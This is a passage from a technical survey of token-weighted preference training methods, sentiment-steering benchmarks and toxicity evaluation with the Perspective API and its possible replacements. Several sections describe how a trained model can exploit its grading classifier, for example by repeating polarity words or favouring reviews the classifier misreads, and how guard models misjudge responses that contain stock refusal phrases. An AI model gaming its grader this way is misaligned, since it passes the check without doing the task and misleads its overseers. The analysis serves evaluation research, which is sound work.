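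Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* that the two responses in a pair often contain identical or similar content. They call this content ambiguous because DPO makes it more likely in one response and less likely in the other. Their method, AAO, gives such content less weight. In the cake pair, this would reduce the weight of "opens the oven" and keep that of "fool".

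Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, object that AAO compares tokens by their input vectors, which ignore context. If one response has "2 + 3" and the other wrongly has "3 + 2", differing only in order, every number has a match, so AAO treats the mistake as shared content. They also criticise TI-DPO, which weights a token by how strongly the output depends on it, as measured by the size of a gradient combined with the token's position in the response. The gradient's size shows that a token matters, but not whether penalising it would help or harm the preferred response.

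GAW-PO tries to measure that directly. For each token of the rejected response, it computes the gradient $g_t$ of the token's log probability. It then takes the inner product with two other gradients, one for the chosen response in the same pair and one averaged over all chosen responses. The larger of the two products is the token's score $s_t$, and the weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

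A high score means that making the token less likely would also make good responses less likely, so the token gets a low weight. Tokens in chosen responses all keep a weight of 1. Computing gradients over 7 billion parameters for every token would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues use a small adapter attached to the model. The calculation still takes about 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs, compared with 40 for a training run.

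They say that conflicting tokens keep weights close to 1, but the formula only produces weights between σ(−1), about 0.27, and σ(1), about 0.73. If "fool" had the highest possible weight and the three words after it had the lowest, its share of the downward push on the four words would rise from a quarter to just under half.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with several methods and averaged each version's scores on 11 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. One method was TIS-DPO, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, which takes its weights from the gap between two models trained towards opposite preferences.

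| Method | Learning rate, in millionths | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 39.86 |
| DPO | 2 | 41.02 |
| AAO | 2 | 40.52 |
| TI-DPO | 5 | 40.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 2 | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 10 | 41.99 |

AAO and TI-DPO did no better than DPO here, although the researchers ran both in simplified forms. GAW-PO's lead over DPO is hard to interpret because GAW-PO used five times the learning rate. When Dutulescu and colleagues ran both methods at the higher rate, the two behaved similarly for larger values of β. This suggests the learning rate explains much of the lead in the table, which uses a β of 0.1.

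GAW-PO's advantage is clearer when β is very small. At 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.82. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced 45.73, and random weights produced 44.46. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore comes from penalising rejected responses less, whichever words they contain. Choosing the tokens by their gradients adds 2.1 points over the uniform weight, more than half of it from one coding benchmark.

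The equations of Yuan and colleagues help explain the effect of a uniform weight. In the earlier example, the chosen response changed by −2C and the rejected one by −4C. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, they change by about +4.1C and +4.2C. The chosen response no longer becomes less likely, but this step barely changes the gap between the two.

Zhu and colleagues designed PORT to cope with wrong labels. They prove that the weights minimising an upper bound on the damage have the form

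$$w_t \propto e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla \delta_t\|}$$

where η is the probability that the label is wrong, λ is a constant, and $\|\nabla\delta_t\|$ measures how strongly position t affects the parameters. Since nobody knows η, PORT replaces the exponent with a comparison of probabilities. It ranks all the tokens in a training batch by the probability the model gives them, and lines up the two responses position by position. If $F_w$ and $F_l$ are the percentile ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at one position, the weight is

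$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{\,\rho\,(F_l - F_w)}$$

If the model assigns a much higher probability to a rejected token than to the chosen one, that is a sign that the label is wrong. The constant ρ must be negative to reduce the weight in such cases. In tests on Anthropic's dialogues and on AlpacaFarm, Zhu and colleagues report that PORT handled noisy labels better than methods that treat each response as a unit.

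Comparing responses position by position works for the cake pair, where "cook" lines up with "fool". But most paired responses differ in length and wording, so the twentieth token of one has no particular relation to the twentieth token of the other.

### Role and surface form

In the three rejected answers for which Dutulescu and colleagues print weights, the same token can have a high weight in one place and a low weight in another. One prompt asked for only a list of drug combinations. The answer broke that instruction by opening with the marker that begins a code block, and the marker got a high weight. The same marker got a low weight in an answer to a prompt without that instruction. In a chemistry answer, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

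The drug answer also contained an invented combination of siRNA (a laboratory technique) and a gene called ASS1. The token "ASS" got a high weight because it began the invented combination, while the "1" that completed the name got a low weight. A filter that uses a list of obscenities might flag "ASS" as a swearword.

These examples suggest that a token's role in the answer matters more than its surface form. This conflicts with a simple version of the word-cue view, in which each word has a fixed effect on preference. Role also matters for insults, because a method that weights every "idiot" heavily would train the model away from counterspeech as well as abuse.

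But GAW-PO's weights come from a model's gradients, not from people. They show which tokens training could penalise without harming good responses, but an annotator may have rejected the answer for a different reason. Someone skimming the chemistry answer might have disliked its repeated "Strongly basic" without checking the chemistry. The three examples also concern errors of fact and format, which inherently depend on context. They don't show how often annotators respond to surface form, for example by disliking a swearword wherever it appears.

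### Whether weighting corrects a misleading cue or strengthens it

Suppose an annotator rejects an accurate answer because it contains a friendly swearword. A method that puts most of the weight on the swearword improves on DPO by penalizing the accurate content less, but it also trains the model more strongly to avoid the swearword.

A small calculation shows how large the second effect can be. In this example, a rejected answer contains a swearword and a five-word false claim, and the claim is the true reason for the rejection. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the chosen answer and assumes that each token's log probability falls in proportion to its weight. The margin has to reach 1.2, with β at 0.1.

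| Weights | Fall in the swearword's log probability | Fall for each word of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every token | 2 | 2 |
| 1 on the swearword, 0.2 on the claim | 10 | 2 |

Both rows produce the same margin and so the same loss. The swearword becomes about 7 times less likely in the first row and about 22,000 times less likely in the second, where the weights are applied. The change to the false claim is the same in both. If the swearword had been the true reason for the preference, the same weights would have concentrated the change on the right word.

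A learned mask has no way to tell these cases apart. If we treat each reward weight in SparsePO as adjustable by itself, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of a chosen token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_t} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,q_t$$

and the sign reverses for a rejected token. Training therefore raises the weight of chosen tokens that have already become more likely and of rejected tokens that have already become less likely. A larger weight then gives those tokens a stronger push. This feedback favours any word that predicts the labels, whether it caused them or merely accompanied the cause. Sharing one mask network across all pairs softens the effect for words that appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses, but not for a word that annotators consistently reject.

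Selective Preference Optimization, by Yang and colleagues, has a similar weakness. As Christopoulou and colleagues describe it, a first model learns from the preference data and identifies the tokens with the most informative rewards, and a second round of DPO trains only on those tokens. If the first model has learned to rely on a misleading word, the second round is likely to keep that word and may discard the context that would have corrected the error.

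PORT protects against random errors, but could make a consistent bias worse. If the friendly swearword that 60 annotators in 100 reject ranks at the 10th percentile of probability and the clean alternative ranks at the 60th, then with γ at 1 and ρ at −1, a label against the swearword gets a weight of 1.65 and a label in its favour gets 0.61. If the two replies differ only in this word and the weights stay fixed, training settles at an implied preference of about 73% for the clean reply, although only 60% of people prefer it. Rare words are most exposed to this effect, and swearwords are rare in the formal text that assistants usually write.

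Correcting for a cue requires some information about why the annotator chose as they did. Christopoulou and colleagues describe a method that trains a classifier on GPT-4's judgements of individual tokens. This supplies such information but replaces the annotator's reasons with GPT-4's. Annotators could also mark the words that influenced them, which would help with an obvious insult but less with a cue they hadn't noticed.

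To measure how weighting affects what a model learns from a misleading cue, researchers could take pairs with reliable labels and insert a harmless word, such as "indeed", into 80% of the rejected responses and 20% of the chosen ones. They would train one model with equal weights and one with each weighting method, then compare how much probability each model gives to new replies with and without the word. Zhu and colleagues' tests with flipped labels come closest to this design, but they don't link the errors to any particular word.

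## Measuring sentiment steering

The DPO, TDPO and SparsePO papers all use film reviews to test their methods on sentiment steering, which means making a model write more positively or more negatively.

### The standard test

Researchers train several copies of the film-review version of GPT-2 Large, each with a different β, on pairs labelled by a classifier. At intervals, often every 100 training steps, they have each copy complete the openings of unseen reviews. They then calculate the completions' average classifier score and the copy's KL divergence from the reference model. The usual classifier is a large version of RoBERTa, a network built to analyse text rather than generate it. DPO's developers chose it because the default classifier's scores were somewhat inaccurate.

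The divergence covers the whole completion. A value of 4 means that the logarithm of the probability ratio averages 4, so a typical completion is about 55 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. At a value of 12, it is about 163,000 times as likely.

Suppose that three training runs produce these models:

| Model | Average score | KL divergence | On the Pareto frontier? |
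|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 12 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 0.88 | 6 | No |

B dominates C, meaning that it scores higher and has diverged less, so there is no reason to choose C. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. A scores 0.05 higher than B but has diverged by 8 more units, so A is the better choice only if avoiding one unit of divergence is worth less than about 0.006 of score.

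All three models have diverged much further than their scores require. Suppose that half of the reference model's completions score 1 and the other half score 0. The cheapest way to raise the average score to s is to multiply the probability of every positive completion by one factor and that of every negative completion by another. The divergence is then

$$s\log(2s) + (1-s)\log\big(2(1-s)\big)$$

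which is 0.37 for a score of 0.90 and 0.49 for a score of 0.95. Even a model that wrote only positive reviews would need a divergence of just log 2, or 0.69. The other 3.6 units of B's divergence must come from changes that the score doesn't require, such as overusing a few stock phrases. The graph can't show what those changes are.

### What the frontiers show

DPO's developers compared it with several other methods in 22 training runs. The main comparison was with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO had the highest score at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly instead of a reward model's estimates. Both methods have the same optimal solution in theory, so DPO apparently came closer to it. But PPO is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

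ODPO, the method in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, takes account of the gap between two reviews' rewards. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(M-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log(r_w - r_l)$$

where M is DPO's margin and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected reviews. The paper presents the offset Δ as an extra requirement, but the logarithm is negative when the rewards differ by less than 1, so for close pairs ODPO demands less than DPO does. At the start of training, the coefficient on each token is β × g/(1 + g), where g is the gap between the rewards. Under DPO, it is β × 0.5 for every pair.

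The table shows the effect on four invented pairs, given the reward's jump at the classifier's threshold.

| Probability of "positive" for the two reviews | Reward gap | Offset | Coefficient divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.05 | 1.94 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.94 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 |

ODPO therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the classifier labels one review positive and the other negative. The second pair gets nearly twice the weight of the third, although the two reviews in the second pair are almost equally positive.

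The researchers trained models with DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β, using a smaller classifier based on DistilBERT. ODPO produced every point on the joint frontier with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500. These percentages don't show how far apart the two methods were, since a tiny lead at every point would give 100%. The 66% could come from a frontier with only three points.

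Another of their experiments is more informative about why ODPO works. With the logarithmic offset, models reached a score of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4. They needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same score when the offset was the reward gap itself, which is never negative. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from nearly ignoring close pairs, though ODPO did better than DPO overall with either offset.

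Zeng and colleagues found that both versions of TDPO, which adds a divergence term for each token, had a better frontier than DPO, and that the second version had the best. But they ran DPO only with β at 0.1, while they tried several values of α, the second version's extra parameter. High values of α made it hard to raise the score at all.

Christopoulou and colleagues later ran a broader comparison, with β ranging from 0.01 to 20. They included SimPO, their own masks and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises the model when a chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

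| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DPOP | Very low divergence, with lower scores than the other methods |
| SimPO and TDPO, first version | More divergence and higher scores |
| TDPO, second version | Slightly more divergence than the first version, but no higher scores |
| Activation-based mask | Higher scores than DPO at moderate divergence, and similar to SimPO and the first version of TDPO |
| Learned masks, separate | A much wider range of divergence, with scores as high as the activation-based mask |
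| Learned mask, shared | Also a wide range, with slightly lower scores |

This comparison doesn't reproduce the advantage that Zeng and colleagues found for the second version of TDPO. The results may differ because the two teams used different settings, including different values of α.

The comparison is also less favourable to SparsePO than its developers suggest. Christopoulou and colleagues count it as a strength that the learned masks allow more divergence with little or no loss in score, but on a frontier, a model that diverges more for the same score is worse. Extra divergence could be worthwhile if it made the reviews more varied, as the developers intend, but the graph doesn't measure variety. The activation-based mask, which doesn't learn which words decided the labels, has the better result by the test's own standard.

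These results cannot be combined into one ranking because the experimental setups differed. The DPO experiments, for example, used 150,000 pairs, while the ODPO experiments used at most 10,000 and a different classifier. All the experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters and no earlier training as an assistant. The methods could rank differently on a current model that already writes a positive review when asked.

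### One classifier as labeller and grader

In each of these experiments, the same classifier labelled the training pairs and graded the trained model. Its scores can still be used to compare training methods, but they may not match how positive a reader would find the reviews.

Suppose 48% of the reference model's completions are positive and another 2% are negative reviews that the classifier mistakes for positive. Some of the misclassified reviews might be sarcastic, and others might be strings of cheerful words with no clear meaning. The table shows two models that the classifier would give a perfect score.

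| | Really positive | Mistaken for positive | Classifier's score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups grow in proportion | 96% | 4% | 100% | 0.69 |
| The mistaken group grows faster | 70% | 30% | 100% | 1.08 |

The second model exploits the classifier's mistakes, and nearly a third of its reviews would fail to convince a reader. Yet its divergence is only 1.08, far below model B's 4. A low divergence rules out the repetitive gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a KL penalty, but it does not stop a model from relying on polarity words.

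Repeating polarity words is an obvious way to exploit a classifier, because each one adds to the evidence of positive sentiment. The frontier results don't show how often the trained models did this, but Christopoulou and colleagues remark that the task is somewhat trivial, since the model seems able to identify the important words before preference training.

### Ways to check the score

The easiest check is to grade the same reviews with a second classifier that had no part in the labelling. If the second classifier's average score rises much less than the first's, the model has probably learned something specific to the first classifier. If both scores rise equally, the result is more credible, but the classifiers may still share a weakness, such as overrating the word "wonderful" because they learned from similar reviews.

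Human readers can supply a more independent judgement, as long as they don't know which model wrote each review. They should rate how positive a review is separately from how well it is written, though one rating may still influence the other, as seems to have happened in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

Fluency is often measured by perplexity, which is low when another language model finds the text easy to predict. Repetition can lower perplexity, because after ten uses of "great" an eleventh is easy to predict. Researchers can detect repetition with Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. "A great film, a great cast, a great score" has eight such sequences, six of them different, so it scores 0.75. The word "great" written nine times also has eight, but they are all the same, so it scores 0.125.

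Distinct-2 computed within a single review can't detect a model that writes the same well-phrased review for every prompt. Detecting this requires comparing reviews with each other, for example with self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences they share.

Relevance to the prompt matters because some openings already express an opinion. After "This is the worst", a natural continuation is negative, but the classifier gives a higher score to a continuation that abruptly praises the film. Researchers could report results for such openings separately to show how much of the gain comes from reviews that contradict themselves.

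The most direct test for reliance on polarity words uses sentences in which the words and the meaning point in different directions:

| Invented sentence | Polarity words | Opinion of the film |
|---|---|---|
| A wonderful story with a wonderful cast. | Positive | Positive |
| Wonderful, another two hours I'll never get back. | Positive | Negative |
| Never dull, and without one weak scene. | Negative | Positive |
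| A dull story with a weak cast. | Negative | Negative |

A classifier that relies on words will give high scores to the first two sentences, while one that relies on meaning will give them to the first and third. After testing the classifier, researchers could ask readers to sort the trained model's reviews into the same four groups. If the second group grew, that would mean the model had learned to use positive words without expressing a positive opinion.

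### Adding a vector during generation

Researchers can also steer sentiment without training the model. As the model writes, they add a fixed vector to its internal vector for the text so far. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested this on summaries. Unlike with film reviews, a reader can compare each summary with its source to see whether the steering introduced false claims.

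To find the vector, they used 100 pairs of sentences written by Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Each pair has one positive and one negative sentence on the same topic. If $a(x)$ is the model's internal vector at the end of sentence x, the steering vector is

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\big)$$

and the researchers add λs at one layer as the model writes. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative value makes the text more negative. Because the two sentences have parallel structure, polarity words may account for much of the difference between them. The vector could therefore represent vocabulary as much as opinion.

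The researchers tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 with VADER, the lexicon-based program, and with a separate neural classifier. The researchers had used neither tool to create the vector, and the two gave similar results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

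| Method | Average sentiment | Change from the neutral prompt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, λ = −2 | −0.55 | −0.47 | 0.3 |
| Steering, λ = −1 | −0.30 | −0.22 | 0.4 |
| Prompt asking for a negative emphasis | −0.30 | −0.22 | 0.3 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | – | 0.5 |
| Prompt asking for a positive emphasis | 0.27 | +0.35 | 0.4 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.20 | +0.28 | 0.5 |
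| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.79 | +0.87 | 0.1 |

The paper's table doesn't label its last column as standard deviations, but the values are far too large to be standard errors for samples of this size. At a strength of 2, the summaries became very positive and varied little in sentiment, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. News stories differ in tone, and so did their summaries under the neutral prompt. With so little variation, a summary of a disaster would have to sound nearly as positive as one of a sporting victory.

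This large change in sentiment probably came with a loss of quality. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, measures of similarity to human-written summaries were stable at steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. Strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged every model's summaries, and smaller models were more fragile.

Braun and colleagues report that models steered towards positive sentiment sometimes invented good news that was missing from the article, and that models steered towards negative sentiment invented bad news. At still higher strengths, the text collapsed into repeated words associated with the steering direction. An invented success raises the sentiment score just as a true one does, so judging by the score alone would count summaries with invented good news as improvements.

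Prompts had almost no effect on quality. They shifted sentiment less than steering did in small models but about as much in large ones, so a test of sentiment steering on a current model should include a plain request for a positive tone. Adding a prompt also reduced the steering strength needed. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted average sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift.

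The researchers also tried leaving out the vector whenever the model's internal measure of the text's positivity was above the average for positive training sentences. They compared this with constant steering at a strength of 1 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Texts | Change in the sentiment effect | Change in the loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| News articles | −0.12 | −0.05 |
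| Scientific papers | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Negative numbers in the last column mean less damage. For chat messages, quality improved without measurably weakening the effect on sentiment, but for the other texts some of the steering effect disappeared. Results varied widely between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the change in sentiment on news articles. Braun and colleagues compared their automatic measures with the judgements of an AI model but used no human raters, and they didn't compare steering with preference training.

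Work on steering other traits suggests that fluency measures can miss some of the damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), which steers the personality traits of Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity and knowledge tests didn't predict the decline in coherence, and a test of instruction following didn't detect its early stages. Steering towards an extreme trait broke coherence at lower strengths than steering towards neutral behaviour did. If sentiment works similarly, an experiment that only makes negative text neutral will underestimate the damage from making neutral text extremely positive.

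*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a closer match between the two kinds of measure. When the researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion with uniform strength, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rose along with the loss of coherence that an AI judge detected. Because the unsteered model's aligned responses were much longer than the steered ones, the researchers based some comparisons on only the first 50 tokens, which would miss any repetition that begins later.

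## Measuring toxicity avoidance

Unlike sentiment steering, which requires a model to write positive text, toxicity avoidance only requires it to leave out toxic text, so bland, irrelevant or meaningless text also gets a good score. A low toxicity score is therefore informative only alongside some measure of what else the model has stopped writing.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The usual test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. They collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, averaging about 12 tokens, as a prompt. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and the Perspective API scores each one for toxicity. Repeated sampling is needed because a single continuation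 would usually miss a slur that the model generates once in 25 tries.

Gehman and colleagues report two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among a prompt's continuations and averages these maxima over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Here are two invented prompts with three continuations each:

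| Prompt | Toxicity scores | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Second | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, and the toxicity probability is 1/2. The plain mean of the six scores is 0.3. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, also reports the plain mean. The two original metrics describe a model's worst behaviour, which is useful to a developer worried about rare failures, but they don't measure how toxic a typical continuation is.

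Both metrics also depend on the number of attempts. If a model writes toxic text 1% of the time, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, with 25 attempts. The chance falls to 10% with the ten attempts used in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, and to 5% with the five used in HELM, a large collection of language model tests.

The table shows results for the prompts that weren't toxic themselves.

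| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 with a list of banned words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 after more training on non-toxic web pages | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Setting the probability of every word on a list of swearwords and slurs to zero hardly lowered GPT-2's toxicity scores from Perspective. Those scores evidently depend on more than the listed words, though GPT-2 may also have switched to insults that the list omits.

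PPLM's lead is less certain than it looks, because Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt from it, instead of 25, to save time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, that reduction alone would lower GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23. Prompts vary, so the real effect is smaller, but unless the scores were corrected for it, the smaller sample would explain part of PPLM's advantage.

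### What a Perspective score means

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered the Perspective API for free since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training text. When the same classifier is used to filter the training text and evaluate the model, the evaluation can't show what the filter wrongly removed.

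Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's instructions let annotators apply the label to comments that met only one of these conditions, so the training labels cover more comments than the definition does.

The API receives text without information about who is speaking, who is being addressed or what was said earlier. In RealToxicityPrompts it doesn't receive the whole sentence either, because researchers score the continuation without the prompt. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) points out that a 20-token continuation can be too short to judge. The cut-off can also split the last word, so a continuation ends in "ass" where the model might have gone on to write "assistant".

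Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that the API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* lets models write up to 512 tokens, or very roughly 2,000 characters of English, so about three-quarters of a full-length continuation may not have affected its score.

Gehman and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. If toxic texts make up a share π of the text under test, and nothing else differs from that set, then the probability that corresponds to a score s is

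$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

When half of the texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has a 90% probability of being toxic. That probability falls to 32% when 5% of the texts are toxic, and to 8% when 1% are. As a model produces toxic text less often, a growing share of its high-scoring texts will therefore be false positives.

Welbl and colleagues combined filtered training data, PPLM and an output filter in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On non-toxic prompts, the model's toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.01. Human annotators agreed that the various methods made the output less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification they often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. At that stage, a further drop in the score may only mean that the model has learned to avoid text the classifier wrongly rates as toxic.

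### Silent retraining and the end of the service

Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published in 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the number classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper gives the reduction as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat this figure, though the two counts imply 46%.

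Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored existing continuations from the 37 models in HELM when the benchmark was only about six months old. HELM ranks models by the share of continuations that are toxic. This share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

The updates also changed the scores of detoxification methods. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% with no change in its output. That drop is about three times the improvement Gehman and colleagues got by banning words. If a researcher compares a new method's score with an older published one, much of the apparent progress could come from Jigsaw's updates.

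Rescoring everything at once avoids this problem, but it will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers were still relying on the API shortly before that date, for example in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 replication study.

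Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of scores for use after the closure. Between May and August 2026, they submitted 6.16 million records from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the rest were in languages the API doesn't support. For each record, the archive contains an identifier, the time of the query and scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It doesn't include the texts, so users have to fetch them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer exist.

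Researchers can run a new classifier on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but they can't use the archive to score a new model's output. Close agreement with Perspective wouldn't show that the new classifier is accurate, since it might have learned Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with published weights.

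### Replacement scorers

None of the available classifiers is an obvious successor. The table summarises the objections of Hartmann and colleagues.

| Scorer | Where its definition of toxicity comes from | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Comments that Jigsaw released for three competitions | It has the same unclear definition, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent |
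| OpenAI's moderation service | Thirteen fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Instructions from the user | Results depend on instructions that researchers rarely record with a version number |

The warning about Detoxify also applies to the toxicity scores in Yang and colleagues' experiments on toxic neurons, which came from this classifier.

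Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They can take the conversation into account, but they also rely on lexical cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models tend to classify harmful responses as safe when they contain stock refusal phrases, because these phrases almost always appear with a "harmless" label in the training data.

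A general language model can also act as the judge. It can use the context, and a researcher can tell it to distinguish quoting an insult from using one, but it is less clear whether it will do so reliably. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels about origin, date or social group to responses, and found that judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the labels in their explanations. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), superficial noise in a text made judges' assessments of social bias unstable.

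Both studies show that judges react to superficial features, but neither varied toxic terms, so they don't show whether judges react to swearwords. A direct test would give the judge pairs such as "You idiot" and "He called me an idiot", along with threats that contain no toxic terms, and compare its verdicts with those of human readers. In some trials, researchers should also ask for a verdict without an explanation, because a judge's stated reasons may leave out the word that changed its verdict.

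### Missed toxicity and false alarms

Hartmann and colleagues describe studies in which Perspective missed hate speech that depends on background knowledge. It also did poorly at detecting political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.33 out of 1 even with the best threshold. Researchers often use the toxicity score to measure incivility, although that isn't quite what Jigsaw designed it to detect.

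Toxicity scores can also be inconsistent across languages. In one comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A multilingual model that switched from English insults to Hindi ones could therefore appear to become less toxic.

A toxicity classifier that misses polite prejudice can make a model seem less toxic when it has mostly changed its wording. Suppose that, of 100 continuations from a model, 10 contain insults and another 5 express prejudice politely. After training, none contain insults but 12 express prejudice politely. The classifier would measure a fall in toxicity from 10% to zero, while a careful reader would find a fall from 15% to 12%.

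Toxicity classifiers can flag harmless text because it contains particular words. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" received a toxic score because it named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective often flags reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and African American English. Hate against marginalised groups often goes undetected. A filter can therefore remove harmless posts by members of these groups while letting through abuse aimed at them.

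Hartmann and colleagues say that outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their cause, because Jigsaw didn't document its annotators or labelling procedure in detail. Annotators might have misread the dialect, or the training comments might have contained more abuse alongside identity terms. Christian and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the low scores that reward models gave to "Jews" and "Black people".

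### Text by and about minorities

A detoxification method that relies on a biased classifier can make a model avoid whole topics and dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this with four methods on GPT-2 Medium. One method continues training on non-toxic comments, and another generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. PPLM uses a classifier to steer the model during generation, and GeDi uses a second language model.

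Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets, some in African American English and some that mentioned minority identities. They compared the results with perplexity on tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The tweets in the two dialects were matched in meaning, so topic can't explain the difference in perplexity between the dialects.

Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on the white-aligned tweets. Increasing GeDi's strength raised this ratio to almost 400.

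To check whether models with high perplexity still wrote sensible continuations, Xu and colleagues gave them the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after the African American English prompts. The largest loss was in relevance. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones.

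Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the training comments. They argue that annotators unfamiliar with African American English mistake it for toxicity, and that identity terms occur alongside toxic labels because many toxic comments attack minorities. This is plausible, but all four methods learned from the same comments, with no comparison to more accurate labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The methods also learned from comments on news sites but were tested on tweets, and the difference between the two may be greater for African American English.

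Welbl and colleagues found similar losses in their larger model. Detoxification made it worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about marginalised groups or in African American English. They warn that such a model will produce less text about these groups, including positive text.

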